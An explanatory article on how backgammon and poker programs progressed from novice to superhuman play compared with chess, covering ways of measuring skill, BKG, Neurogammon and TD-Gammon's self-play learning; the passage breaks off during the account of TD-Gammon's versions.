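# How backgammon and poker programs reached and passed the best human players, compared with chess

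## The two games, and how a program's level is measured against people

Backgammon and poker mix skill with chance, and programmers have tried to make computers good at both since the 1970s. In each game, programs started far below an ordinary club player and eventually surpassed the best professionals. Along with chess, Go and draughts, the two games are among the few activities in which people can date a machine's progress from novice to champion.

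In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, a January 2015 post on the blog of the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace wrote that chess programs took about four decades to get from beating beginners to passing Garry Kasparov. She added that AI for backgammon and poker "seems to have progressed similarly, though backgammon took about 2 rather than 4 decades". She counted this pattern as evidence that general AI might also be slow to cross the human range. Grace had graphs for chess and Go but gave no data for backgammon or poker. She promised "more detailed descriptions of progress in board games", but AI Impacts never followed up with a page on either game.

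AI Impacts' reference page, *The range of human intelligence*, covers chess, Go, draughts, the handling of objects and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* The group left out Texas hold'em because it had not looked into the game enough. Its later index, *Range of human performance*, lists crossing times for chess, Go, draughts, StarCraft and the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy. Neither list includes backgammon, so checking whether two decades is right for that game means going back to the papers on the programs.

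The *human range* of a game is the span of skill from a beginner to the best player alive. The *crossing time* is the number of years between the first program to reach a stated lower level and the first to reach a stated upper level. The levels need to be stated because a crossing time may cover only part of the human range. For example, AI Impacts puts the human range in chess at about 800 to 2800 rating points, but its crossing time of forty years covers only 1300 to 2800, which leaves out the bottom quarter of the range.

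### Backgammon

In backgammon, two players roll dice to race fifteen checkers each in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. The first to take all their checkers off the end wins. Tesauro (1995), who wrote the program TD-Gammon, points out in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that two further rules make this race hard to play well. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker, called a "blot", sends it back to the start, and its owner must bring it in again before moving any other checker. Two or more checkers on a point block the other side from landing there, and several such points in a row make a wall. A bold move that starts a wall often leaves a blot, so players must constantly weigh position against risk.

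In backgammon, a plain win is worth one point. A "gammon", in which the loser has taken no checkers off, is worth two, and a "backgammon", a rarer and worse loss, is worth three. Players can also use the doubling cube to offer to double the stakes. The opponent then either declines and loses the current stake, or accepts and alone holds the right to offer the next double. Suppose the opponent would win with probability p, and ignore gammons and later doubles. Declining loses 1 point. Accepting is worth 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 points on average, which is better than −1 whenever p is above 25%. So a program that ranks its moves correctly can still make doubling errors if it misjudges its chances of winning.

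In backgammon, both players see the whole board, and the dice are the only source of chance. People play either separate games for money, with results averaged in points per game (ppg), or a match to a fixed number of points. A position's *equity* is the expected number of points from it.

### Texas hold'em

In poker, each player receives two private cards that the other players cannot see, and a round of betting follows. The dealer then turns up three shared cards, then a fourth, then a fifth, with another round of betting after each step. On their turn, a player can fold (give up the hand), match the current bet, or raise it. If more than one player is still in at the end, the player with the best five-card hand from the private and shared cards wins the pot. Two forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, ensure that there is always money in the pot.

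Poker players hide their cards from each other, but a player who bets only with strong hands reveals a strong hand by betting. Good players therefore bluff, and they vary how they play the same cards so that opponents cannot work out their hand from their bets. Backgammon players do not need to do this because both can see the whole position.

The variants differ a good deal in difficulty. In *limit* hold'em, the rules fix the size of a bet and the number of raises. In *no-limit*, a player may bet any amount up to all their chips. *Heads-up* means two players, and the other common format seats six. Researchers state win rates in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h). A heads-up player who folds every hand alternately loses half a big blind and a whole one, an average of 750 mbb/h, so a program that loses more than that would do better by always folding. Kim and Sandholm (2026) write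 in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* that poker players regard a win rate of 100 mbb/h as immense.

### Names for the levels

This section uses six names for levels of play. The backgammon figures are estimates by Bill Robertie, a former world champion, and were collected by Tesauro. Robertie's names for the levels differ slightly, so his "advanced" appears here beside "expert".

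| Level | Meaning | Average against world-class backgammon players |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | Knows the rules and little more | No estimate |
| Intermediate | Beats beginners, loses steadily to tournament players | Loses well over 1 ppg (weak) down to 0.3–0.4 ppg (very strong) |
| Expert | Has a decent chance in open tournaments, or plays poker for a living | Loses 0.2–0.25 ppg |
| World class | About level with the best few people | Within a few hundredths of a point of even |
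| Superhuman | Expected to win against every human player over a long enough match | Wins |
| Solved | No opponent, human or machine, can beat it on average | Even or better |

The lower rows are nearly empty for poker. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that grew out of an AI Impacts prompt, tried to date the crossing and found that researchers had tested their programs almost exclusively against professionals and other programs. Nobody arranged long matches against beginners. Any estimate of how long poker programs took to cross the human range is therefore fairly firm at the upper end of that range but uncertain at the lower end.

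### Match results, and the luck in them

The obvious way to compare a program with a person is to let them play, and over a short match luck can easily swamp the difference. If single results have a standard deviation s, the average over n of them has a standard error of s/√n. By the usual convention an edge stands out from zero once it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Take a standard deviation of 10 big blinds per hand and a true edge of 50 mbb/h, which is 0.05 big blinds. The number of hands needed is then

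n = (1.96 × 10 / 0.05)² ≈ 154,000.

Even with that many hands, the observed average falls short of the threshold half the time. An 80% chance of reaching it requires about 314,000 hands.

The assumed standard deviation of 10 big blinds per hand is realistic. In *AIVAT* (2016), Burch, Schmid and colleagues had a program play a million hands of heads-up no-limit against itself and measured a standard deviation of about 13, which raises the 154,000 hands to roughly 260,000. Kim and Sandholm's figures for a six-player experiment imply about 9. With 13, the margin of error over 80,000 hands is still 90 mbb/h. This agrees with the result that Burch and colleagues report for a 2015 match of that length. The program Claudico lost to four professionals by slightly more than 90 mbb/h, and after seven days of play the result was only on the edge of significance.

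Measuring skill takes fewer trials in backgammon than in poker, but people also play far fewer of them. At least one point changes hands in every game, so between equal players the standard deviation is at least 1 point per game, and gammons and the doubling cube raise it further. Forty games therefore leave a 95% margin of error of at least 1.96/√40 = 0.31 points per game, which is wider than the gap between an expert and a world-class player. Detecting an edge of 0.05 points per game would take more than 1,500 games, but Tesauro notes that tests against human masters usually last only a few dozen.

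Organisers can reduce the effect of luck in poker matches by using duplicate deals. Two tables play the same cards with the seats exchanged, so if the program holds the aces at one table, a human holds them at the other. Only the combined score counts. The luck of the deal largely cancels, and the remaining score comes from hands that the two tables bet differently.

Burch and colleagues' method, AIVAT, goes further and corrects the score after every card. It starts from a rough estimate of what each situation is worth. Suppose a hand is worth an average of 2 big blinds to the program before the last card, and the card raises this to 8. AIVAT subtracts the 6 gained by luck. If the card had lowered the value to −1, AIVAT would have added 3. The corrections for all possible cards, weighted by their probabilities, sum to zero, so the average score stays right even when the estimates are poor,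 though poor estimates remove less noise. AIVAT corrects for the program's own random choices in the same way, since their probabilities are recorded, and it averages over the other private cards the program might have held.

Correcting for the cards alone cut the standard deviation by 18% in their test. The full method cut it by 68%, to about 4 big blinds. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so the full method needs about a tenth as many hands, or about 25,000 instead of 260,000 for the 50 mbb/h edge. *PokerSkill* (2026), a paper on language models that play poker, reports that a newer implementation cuts the number by a factor of thirty, so 5,000 hands give the same precision as 150,000 without the correction.

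The corrected score can have the opposite sign from the raw score. Over 10,000 hands against professionals, the six-player program Pluribus lost 70 mbb/h in chips, with a standard error of 88, while its AIVAT-corrected score was a win of 48, with a standard error of 25. The two results don't conflict, because the first is too noisy to rule out the second. But readers have to trust the correction, and Kim and Sandholm show how it can go wrong. They fitted the value estimates to the same hands they were evaluating, and all fourteen players in the data came out as winners of more than 2,000 mbb/h, which is impossible in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. They recommend finalizing the estimates before looking at any results, and know of no published evaluation that broke this rule.

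### Ratings

Chess has a better summary of many results, the Elo rating. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the expected score of the stronger player is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. For d = 200 the power of ten is 10^(−0.5) = 0.316, and 1/1.316 = 0.76. The official table of the international chess federation, in the rating regulations of FIDE (2023), has the same 0.76 for differences of 198 to 206 points. The 400 is only a matter of convenience. American chess already treated 200 points as the width of a class, and a divisor of twice that gives a player one class up very nearly a 75% score, as course notes from the University at Buffalo, *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), work out.

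A 200-point rating advantage becomes clear after about ten to fifteen chess games. The contrast with the poker figures above explains much of why the record of chess programs is so much clearer. Ratings can also compare players whose strengths are too far apart to measure in a direct match. A player rated 800 would score only about one point in 100,000 games against a player rated 2800, but each can play others nearer their own strength, and those results link the two ratings. However, a rating has meaning only within the pool of players who produced it.

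Backgammon servers adapted the formula, with a change that makes the numbers incomparable with those of chess. On FIBS, an early internet server, the stronger player's chance of winning a match to N points is

1 − 1 / (10^(d√N/2000) + 1),

as freerangestats.info's *Simulating backgammon players' Elo ratings* (2015) records, with some doubt about whether the square root has any theoretical basis. A 200-point edge then gives 56% in a one-point match and 65% in a match to seven. It reaches the 76% of chess only in a match to 25. It would be a mistake, then, to lay a span of backgammon ratings beside a span of chess ratings and call the longer one the wider human range.

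### Errors

Backgammon players now judge individual decisions, because the result alone wastes most of the information in a game. They use a *rollout*, in which a computer takes each candidate move, plays the resulting position to the end several thousand times with different dice, and averages the outcomes. The size of an error is the equity, or average outcome, that the player gave up by choosing a worse move. A normal game lasts 50 to 60 moves, so forty games contain over a thousand decisions by each side. The dice that follow a decision do not affect how it is judged.

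The program used to judge moves also makes mistakes. Tesauro reports that this mattered less than one might fear. Experts in the early 1990s found that even an intermediate program gave reliable rollouts of checker moves in most normal positions, though not of doubling decisions. But once programs are the best judges available, a low error rate only shows agreement with them. It cannot by itself establish that a program is right where it differs from the one judging it.

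The free program GNU Backgammon labels players by their average error per move. A beginner gives up 0.026 to 0.035 points per move, an intermediate player 0.012 to 0.018, an expert 0.005 to 0.008 and a world-class player 0.002 to 0.005. These thresholds are conventions, and in 2003 the developers halved the ceiling for "world class" from 0.010 to 0.005, which moved a player at 0.007 down to expert. Jørn (2003) explained on the project's mailing list that they did this partly to match the commercial program Snowie and partly because the label was too easy to earn. The two programs also count moves differently, and GNU Backgammon's error rates average 1.4 times Snowie's for the same play, according to its manual (*Overall rating*).

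### Exploitability

In poker, how good a move is depends on what the player would have done with other cards, so there is often no single best move to compare it with. Researchers instead measure a whole strategy's *exploitability*, which is how much it would lose, on average, to the opponent best able to beat it.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player picks rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of games, loses 30% and draws the rest, for an average profit of 0.1 per game. Always playing rock would break even and always playing scissors would lose 0.1, so paper is the best reply and the player's exploitability is 0.1. A player who picks each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero. When both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and their pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium*. In heads-up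 poker, if the players alternate seats, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average to any opponent. With three or more players there is no such guarantee, because the opponents' combined play can make a player lose even when that player's strategy is part of an equilibrium.

Low exploitability limits how much a player can lose on average to the strongest possible opponent, but it does not predict who wins a given match. Constant paper beats the 40-30-30 player, yet its own exploitability is a full point per game, ten times as high, since anyone who notices can switch to scissors. The equilibrium player only breaks even on average against either of them. Unlike a match result, exploitability does not depend on luck or human opponents, so in a game small enough to compute, it can show that no opponent could beat a program on average. Heads-up no-limit hold'em is not small enough. Burch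 and colleagues describe it as too large for an easy exact calculation of expected results even when both strategies are known, and finding the best possible opponent is harder than that.

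## Backgammon programs from 1974 to 1990: written rules and imitation of experts

Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and a former world champion of correspondence chess, began writing a backgammon program, BKG, in mid-1974. He wanted to study how a program can judge a position. This was hard to study separately in chess because programs also looked many moves ahead, and a good move could come from either the judgement or the search. In backgammon, two dice give 21 different rolls, and each roll allows about 20 plays, so looking even one turn ahead means examining about 400 positions. BKG therefore did almost no searching. It listed the legal plays for its roll, scored each resulting position, and made the play with the highest score.

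No notable program seems to have preceded Berliner's. The Chessprogramming wiki's page *Backgammon* treats him as the pioneer, and its list of publications starts with two of his papers, both from 1977. Shops were showing simple programs at about the same time. Barclay Cooke (1980), in *The Computers*, recalled demonstrating one for a New York department store four or five years earlier. It once made a play that guaranteed the loss of a triple game whatever Cooke rolled next. This is only one man's recollection, but it suggests that at least one program of 1975 or 1976 played as badly as the weakest human players.

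### How BKG judged a position

Much of BKG's early strength came from measuring the danger to its blots. Berliner (1977), in *BKG, a Program That Plays Backgammon*, explains that the first version only added up the ground it would lose if the opponent hit every blot. A small fix excluded blots that had no enemy checker in front of them. The big gain came when Berliner accounted for the distance between each blot and the checkers that might hit it. If nothing blocks the way, a checker three points away hits with 14 of the 36 possible rolls: eleven that contain a 3, the two that combine a 2 and a 1, and double 1. From twelve points away, only double 3, double 4 and double 6 hit.

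The final version of this calculation was seven pages of code. It checked whether the hitting checker had a free point to land on along the way, and it handled several blots at once. Suppose two enemy checkers each threaten a different blot from four points away. Leaving other threats aside, 15 rolls hit something, the same number as if there were only one blot. If one of the blots were three points away instead, 24 rolls would hit. Good players deliberately place their blots so that the opponent needs the same number to hit each of them, which they call duplication. The calculation still assumed that the opponent would always want to hit, even when hitting would break up a useful wall.

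Berliner improved his measure of blockades in a similar way. At first he squared the length of the longest unbroken row of blocked points. Seven in a row then scored 49 and six scored 36, although a seventh point adds nothing because no checker can jump six in a row. The measure also left out blockades with gaps in them. He replaced it with a table covering every pattern of up to seven blocked points among the twelve in front of a checker. For each pattern, the table gave the number of rolls that the checker could legally play.

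BKG combined these measures and smaller terms, such as a penalty for stacking too many checkers on one point, into a single score. When the players were taking their last checkers off, it used tables of the average number of rolls still needed. These tables already made BKG better than people at this small part of the game in 1977. In one position, the best play in the tables averaged 2.739 rolls, and Berliner thought almost every human would instead choose one averaging 2.748.

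By July 1977, after about one person-year of work, Berliner rated his backgammon program intermediate. It solved over 70% of the problems in beginners' books. On 74 problems from a harder book, Tim Holland's *Better Backgammon*, it scored 67% on general positional play and solved all five pure races, but earned only half a mark out of six on advanced defence. A typical problem had about three plausible answers, so Berliner regarded any score up to 33% as little better than chance.

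### The fault at the borders, and SNAC

A fixed weight can express only how much a feature matters on average. For example, putting a lone checker on a point in the hope of securing it next turn is often good early in the game. It becomes worse as the opponent's defences improve, may be right again in a desperate position, and doesn't matter in a race. Berliner therefore sorted positions into classes, such as races, near-races and positions where the two sides were still entangled, and gave each class its own formula.

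BKG played better with classes, but it now went wrong at the borders between them. Berliner (1977), in *Experiences in Evaluation with BKG, a Program That Plays Backgammon*, found that when moving to the next class involved some temporary danger, the program put the move off until it had no safe alternative. By then the danger could be much greater. Berliner first tried adding special terms that applied only when a play changed the class, but found this very difficult to work with. He then had the program pick the best play within each class and compare those plays by their chances of winning the game. In one example, a player could run with a checker and leave a blot that 16 of the 36 rolls would hit. If the opponent missed, the runner would win 85% of the time. If the opponent hit, the runner would need one of two escaping rolls just to get back to an even game. The chance of winning was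 therefore

20/36 × 0.85 + 16/36 × 2/36 × 0.5 = 0.48,

compared with 0.57 for a quieter play. The method was sound, but it needed a reliable winning chance for every class, and Berliner described the ones in his example as very crude.

His lasting solution was to do away with the borders. Berliner (1980), in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, called the method SNAC, for smoothness, nonlinearity and application coefficients. The score had the form

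V = A₁F₁ + A₂F₂ + … + AₙFₙ,

where each F measured a feature of the position and each A, an *application coefficient*, set how much that feature mattered at that stage of the game. The coefficients were not constants. They depended on the position but changed only slowly from move to move.

Suppose a program values a blockade at 18 points while the two sides are entangled and at nothing once they are nearly clear of each other, and the border between the two classes lies where 6 of the 36 rolls fail to get past the blockade. A move that lowers the number of failing rolls from 7 to 5 then loses the program 18 points, although the position has hardly changed, and the program will play badly to avoid that loss. If the program instead multiplies the blockade's value by the fraction of rolls that fail, the value drops only from 18 × 7/36 = 3.5 to 18 × 5/36 = 2.5. Other features can easily outweigh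 a loss of one point.

The coefficients had to change slowly because products are hard to control. If two quantities each range from 0 to 50, their product can reach 2,500, enough to outweigh everything else in the sum. A program may also find a bad way to reduce a product. Berliner gave the example of a program told to minimise suffering, defined as intensity times duration. It might recommend suicide because that reduces the duration to zero.

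Berliner compared the last version without SNAC with the versions that followed:

| Test | BKG 8.0, without SNAC | BKG 9.5 to 9.8, with SNAC |
|---|---|---|
| Problems from Holland's book | 45% | 66% |
| Points won against the best commercial machine | 56% | 78% |
| Matches against people | 0 won, 2 lost | 3 won, 1 lost |

The new versions also won a little over 60% of the points against the old one. SNAC may not account for all of the improvement, since the later programs also had 13 more person-months of work and 15–20% more backgammon knowledge. Berliner thought this could not explain the difference, but he reported no test of the added knowledge without the smoothing. The textbook result is more convincing because he had tuned the old version on those problems, and the new one beat it without such tuning.

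### The match against Luigi Villa

On 15 July 1979 in Monte Carlo, BKG 9.8 beat Luigi Villa of Italy 7–1, a day after he had won the world championship. It was the first time a program had beaten a reigning world champion at any board or card game. The exhibition match was played to seven points for a winner-take-all purse of $5,000. The program ran on a computer at Carnegie Mellon, connected by satellite to a robot in Monte Carlo, and an assistant appointed by the tournament director rolled its dice.

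Berliner (1980) described the five games in *Computer Backgammon*. BKG won the first at doubled stakes. In the second it offered a double, which Villa declined, though the watching experts thought he should have accepted. In the third, BKG accepted a double that it should have declined. It was losing until unlucky rolls forced Villa to leave blots while he was taking his checkers off, and BKG hit one and won. Villa got his only point in the fourth game, when BKG declined a double.

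In the fifth game, again at doubled stakes, BKG was well behind in the race when it gave up its defensive position and ran for home. Over the next twelve turns each, it rolled 31 more pips than Villa, a pip being one point of movement. Berliner gives the standard deviation of a single roll as 4.3 pips, so the standard deviation of the difference over 24 rolls is 4.3 × √24, or about 21. A difference that favourable to BKG should occur about once in fourteen such stretches. Even then, BKG had only about a 20% chance of winning before its last roll, a double 6, which took off its last four checkers and won the game.

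Berliner later went through the moves and found that BKG had missed the best play in 8 of its 73 unforced decisions, though only one of those errors caused it any trouble. Villa had made the technically correct play almost every time. Berliner also gave BKG the 80 unforced decisions Villa had faced, and it chose Villa's move in 51 of them. Of its other 29 choices, he judged one clearly better than Villa's and seven clearly worse, and left the remaining 21 for stronger players to decide.

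These counts depend on the judgement of a man who considered himself only slightly better than his program. Strong players also sometimes disagreed with each other. The professionals in the room approved of BKG's decision to run in the last game, but Cooke called it cowardly, because it left the program 35 pips behind and gave up most of its chances of hitting one of Villa's checkers.

BKG's victory over Villa is very weak evidence that machines had overtaken people at backgammon, though it is sometimes taken as the moment they did. Berliner estimated that a good intermediate player would win a seven-point match against a world-class opponent about a third of the time. A program as good as Villa would win half the time, so the victory was only one and a half times as likely if BKG was Villa's equal as if it was a good intermediate player. Bookmakers had offered odds of 3 to 2 against the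 program, which implies a chance of 40% at most. Paul Magriel, a former world champion who had contributed to BKG, put the program's chance at 35–40%.

Berliner told Villa afterwards that they both knew Villa was the better player, and he rated the program as "Class A, or advanced intermediate". Bill Robertie later estimated, according to Tesauro, that BKG would have lost 0.3 to 0.4 points per game to world-class players, or 12 to 16 points over forty games. An expert loses 0.2 to 0.25 points per game on the same scale, so BKG was still somewhat below expert level five years after Berliner started.

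### The commercial programs of the 1980s

Commercial programs were much weaker. According to Robertie, most of them lost well over 1 point per game to world-class players, which is more than a player would lose by losing every game at the basic stake. The best commercial program before TD-Gammon lost 0.66 points per game. These are one expert's estimates, but they fit Berliner's test, in which BKG 9.5 won 78% of the points over 100 games against the best commercial machine of its day.

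Another commercial program, Gammontool from Sun Microsystems, became the benchmark for the next attempt at a strong player. In *A Parallel Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* (1989), Gerald Tesauro and Terrence Sejnowski called it a competent intermediate program and the best commercial one they had seen. So commercial programs stayed below the level BKG had reached in 1979 throughout the 1980s.

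### A network that copied an expert

Berliner wanted to tune his formulas automatically, but wrote in 1980 that he did not yet know how. Tesauro and Sejnowski found a way in 1987 and described it in *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs a function of that sum. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The programmer chooses the inputs and supplies the answers but never sets the weights by hand.

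Tesauro, a strong player, supplied the answers by scoring moves in 3,202 positions, from −100 for the worst possible move to +100 for the best. About 1,250 of the positions came from textbooks, and most of the rest came from games that he or the network had played. He could score only a few moves in each position. During training the program skipped most of the unscored moves and gave the rest random scores that leaned slightly negative, on the reasoning that a move an expert doesn't mention is probably bad.

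The network had 459 inputs. Most of them described the board before and after a move, but some carried eight features that Tesauro and Sejnowski had chosen by hand. Two of these features, the chance of losing a blot and the strength of a blockade, were ideas that Berliner had spent a long time refining. A separate routine listed the legal moves, and the network only scored them.

The best network won 59% of its games against Gammontool. Changing one ingredient at a time showed where its strength came from:

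| Network | Games won against Gammontool |
|---|---|
| Best network, two hidden layers | 59% (± 3) |
| One hidden layer | 57% (± 5) |
| One hidden layer, half the training positions | 58% (± 5) |
| Gammontool's own features instead of the usual ones | 54% (± 3) |
| No hidden layer | 50% (± 3) |
| No random scores for unscored moves | 45% (± 3) |
| No hand-made features | 41% (± 2) |

A hidden layer is a layer of units between the inputs and the output that lets the effect of one feature depend on others. Without the hand-made features, the network fell well behind Gammontool, so much of its strength still came from human knowledge. The 54% result suggests that training could set the weights of Gammontool's features at least as well as its programmers had, though Tesauro and Sejnowski did not consider this firmly established. Halving the number of examples made no visible difference. With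 margins of error of five points, the test could have missed a modest effect, but it gives little reason to think that more positions of the same kind would have helped much.

Tesauro also played a 20-game match against a later version of the network and lost 11–9. The score overstated the network's strength, because the network made at least one potentially fatal blunder in nine of the games and was lucky enough to win five of those. Tesauro and Sejnowski expected it to win only 35–40% of games against experts over the long run.

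Neurogammon, which Tesauro developed from this work, learned from recorded games between experts. It used neural networks to choose moves and make doubling decisions. In *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad*, Tesauro (1989) reported that the program won all five of its matches at the first Computer Olympiad in London, and called it the first learning program to win a tournament. The results table in Game AI Forum's *1st Computer Olympiad, Backgammon* shows Neurogammon two wins ahead of the runner-up, Video Gammon, in a field that included programs from the chess-computer brands Saitek and Mephisto.

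A program no better than its opponents would win all five matches only once in 32 tries, so Neurogammon was very probably stronger than the rest of the field. But the tournament had no human players, and Tesauro rated Neurogammon as a strong intermediate. He also thought BKG was probably the best backgammon program before TD-Gammon, so the best program of 1989 was probably no stronger than the best one of 1979.

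### Why imitation stalled

Tesauro and Sejnowski noted that a student who learns only from a teacher's instructions cannot surpass the teacher, except in thoroughness and endurance. Tesauro later added that backgammon experts were unreliable teachers. Over about 20 years, they had come to reject many beliefs that nearly all of them had once held, so a program that learned those beliefs would have learned mistakes.

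This limit cannot be the whole explanation, though, because neither program played as well as the experts whose knowledge it used. Neurogammon learned from experts but played like a strong intermediate player. Its makers' main difficulty was getting the experts' knowledge into the program.

One position from the 1989 paper shows the difficulty. White was far behind and could either hit an enemy checker or secure another point at home. Hitting was right, because White was unlikely to get a second chance. The network slightly preferred the home point, scoring it 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.95 for the hit. Adding the position to the training set with a large negative score for the wrong move did not help, because too many other examples favored securing a home point. Tesauro and Sejnowski had to construct about 20 similar positions before the network learned the exception. Such choices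 are very rare in ordinary play, so a large collection of random positions would hardly have covered them. Backgammon has many such exceptions, and someone had to notice each one before writing examples for it.

The network also learned which moves an expert liked or disliked without learning the reasons, and its training did not include the aim of the game, which is to get all the checkers off first. It scored each move in isolation, with no information about the alternatives. A human player could work out that a move was White's last chance to hit, but the network could only add up features that usually went with good moves.

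Improving a program through written rules or imitation of experts required a person to find each weakness and know the right answer to it. Berliner expected that more knowledge and further tuning of the functions would bring BKG to expert level, but he warned that the tuning would be painstaking. In 1987, Tesauro and Sejnowski thought that more hand-made examples could raise their network's score against experts to 45%.

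A program could instead learn from whether it won or lost. Tesauro and Sejnowski considered this in 1987 but chose a human teacher, because learning from results had so far been much less efficient at reaching a high level of play. Tesauro returned to the idea for his next program, TD-Gammon.

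## Backgammon from 1991 to today: learning by self-play and passing the best players

TD-Gammon is a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1992) describes the earliest version, built by Tesauro at IBM, which had only the rules and the result of each game to learn from. He had little theoretical reason to expect it to work. The existing proofs covered only networks without a hidden layer, predicting the outcome of a fixed process. TD-Gammon also chose the moves, so the games it learned from changed as it learned, and it could have settled into a style that worked only against itself.

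### The network and its four outputs

The 198 inputs described only the position and included no strategic knowledge, such as the danger of blots or the usefulness of blockades. For each player and each of the 24 points, three inputs stood for one, two or three checkers, and a fourth gave the number beyond three, for a total of 24 × 2 × 4 = 192 inputs. The other six gave the hit checkers waiting to come back in, the checkers already off the board, and the player to move.

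The inputs fed a layer of up to 40 hidden units, which fed four outputs. These were the estimated probabilities of a plain win for White, a gammon for White, a plain win for Black and a gammon for Black. Tesauro left out the triple-value backgammon because it is so rare. If the four outputs are p₁ to p₄ in that order, the position is worth

p₁ + 2p₂ − p₃ − 2p₄

points to White on average. With outputs of 0.50, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.10, for example, White's equity is 0.50 + 0.30 − 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.35.

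Like BKG, TD-Gammon chose its moves by scoring the position after each legal play, but the score was its network's estimate of the expected payoff for the side moving. During training, the network chose the moves for both sides.

### How temporal-difference learning works

A game of backgammon gives a result only at the end, so a learning program must divide the credit for that result among the positions that led to it. The simplest method is to move the program's estimate of White's chance of winning towards 1 for every position in a game White won, and towards 0 for every position in a game White lost. But if White's true chance in a position is 60%, White will still lose 40% of the games that pass through it, and each of those games moves the estimate the wrong way. These errors average out, but this can take a great many games.

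In 1988 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed an algorithm called TD(λ), which pushes each estimate towards the next one instead of towards the final result. The true value of a position is the average of the true values of the positions that can follow it, weighted by the probability of each roll. The next estimate is therefore a guess at the same quantity with one more roll known, and it usually varies much less than the final result. The algorithm pushes only the last estimate of the game towards the real outcome. Over many games, information about winning and losing spreads back towards the opening.

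After each move, the algorithm changes the weights of the network by

w(t+1) − w(t) = α × [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t.

Here t counts the positions in the game, w is all the weights, and Y(t) is one of the network's outputs for position t. The difference in square brackets is the error, which is how far the next estimate is above or below the current one. The learning rate α is a small number that sets the size of the changes to the weights. The gradient ∇Y(k) gives, for each weight, how much the output for position k would rise if that weight rose slightly, so the weights with the most influence change the most. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the error also corrects the estimates for earlier positions. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Y(t+1). The program adds up the changes for all four outputs.

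The arithmetic is easier to follow in a program that stores a separate number for each position in a table. Each number is then its own weight, with a gradient of 1 for its own position and 0 for every other. Suppose the table gives White a 0.50 chance in the current position and 0.58 in the next, and the learning rate is 0.1. The new estimate is

0.50 + 0.1 × (0.58 − 0.50) = 0.508.

If λ is 0, no other estimate changes. If λ is 0.7, the value Tesauro used, the estimate for the position one move earlier also rises by 0.7 × 0.008 = 0.0056, and the one before that rises by 0.7² × 0.008 = 0.0039. If White then wins and the estimate for the last position was 0.90, that estimate rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.01.

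Backgammon has more than 10²⁰ positions, too many to store in a table, and the same one would almost never come up twice. The largest of the early networks had about 8,000 weights and used the same weights for every position. Correcting the estimate for one position therefore also changed the estimates for similar positions that had never come up.

### What the program learned without expert knowledge

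The weights started at random, so the network played very badly at first. A game between two random players can take several thousand moves. Within a few thousand games, the network was hitting blots, playing safe and building new points. Tesauro noticed that a simple weighted sum can express all of these early ideas, for example by giving every blot a fixed penalty. Such a sum already played better than a typical human beginner.

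The network needed tens of thousands of games to learn ideas that depend on the rest of the board. For example, holding the 7 point, just outside a player's home quarter of the board, is valuable early on because it blocks the opponent and gives the player's other checkers a safe place to land. Once those checkers are home, it becomes a liability. A backgammon player could also recognise patterns in the weights of two hidden units. One roughly measured the lead in the race, and the other the chances of an attack.

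The best network had 40 hidden units and played 200,000 training games, which took two weeks on an IBM workstation. Tesauro tested it against other programs over 10,000 games each, which made the results accurate to within about one percentage point. His figures for human players are estimates.

| Player | Games won against Gammontool |
|---|---|
| Network before training | about 1% |
| Human beginner | about 40% |
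| Best network trained on expert moves, same inputs | 59.4% |
| Decent intermediate human | about 60% |
| Neurogammon | 65% |
| Best self-taught network, no built-in knowledge | 66.2% |
| Self-taught network with Neurogammon's features, still in training | 71% |
| Human expert | about 75% |

The best self-taught network split 10,000 games evenly with Neurogammon and won 55% against the best network trained on expert moves. Its result against Gammontool in the table slightly overstates its strength. Once the two sides had passed each other and only a race remained, Gammontool's own routine finished the game for both players, so the self-taught network's poor play in races did not affect its results in these tests.

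The network trained on expert moves from more than 15,000 positions matched an expert's choices on a separate test set more often than the self-taught network did, but it won fewer games. Tesauro suggested that it copied the expert's preference for long blocking battles but could not handle the positions that resulted. The self-taught network tended to run and to fight over blots. Self-play gave it practice in the positions its style led to, whatever that style was.

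For his master's thesis at Cambridge, Boyan (1992) wrote his own version of the algorithm and confirmed the results, so the learning did not depend on anything peculiar to one program.

### Good moves from inaccurate estimates

The network could pick the better move even when its estimates of the chance of winning were far off. Those estimates were often wrong by about ten percentage points, while the best move and a slightly worse one commonly differ by one point or less. Tesauro gave an example in which move A wins 84.6% of the time and move B wins 84.0%. A network that rates them at 84.2% and 84.3% is very accurate but picks B, while one that rates them at 71.9% and 62.1% is far off on both but correctly picks A.

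The candidate moves for a single roll lead to very similar positions, so the network tended to make much the same error on each, and the errors cancelled when it compared them. Doubling decisions depend on the estimate itself, so the errors do not cancel there. Ignoring gammons and later doubles, a player should accept a double if the chance of winning is above 25%. A program that estimates 27% when the true chance is 20% will therefore accept, and will lose 1.2 points on average instead of the 1 point it would lose by declining.

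TD-Gammon trained without the doubling cube. Tesauro added doubling afterwards by putting the network's estimates into a formula from the 1970s. According to *the neural net backgammon programs*, a web page last updated in January 2001, the backgammon analyst Kit Woolsey found that TD-Gammon accepted too many doubles in certain positions because it underestimated its risk of losing a gammon.

### Matches against leading players

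To get beyond Neurogammon's level, Tesauro added that program's hand-made features to TD-Gammon's inputs, producing version 1.0 late in 1991. The program that first challenged experts therefore learned by self-play but also used human knowledge. Version 1.0 trained on about 300,000 games, version 2.0 on 800,000 and version 2.1 on 1.5 million.

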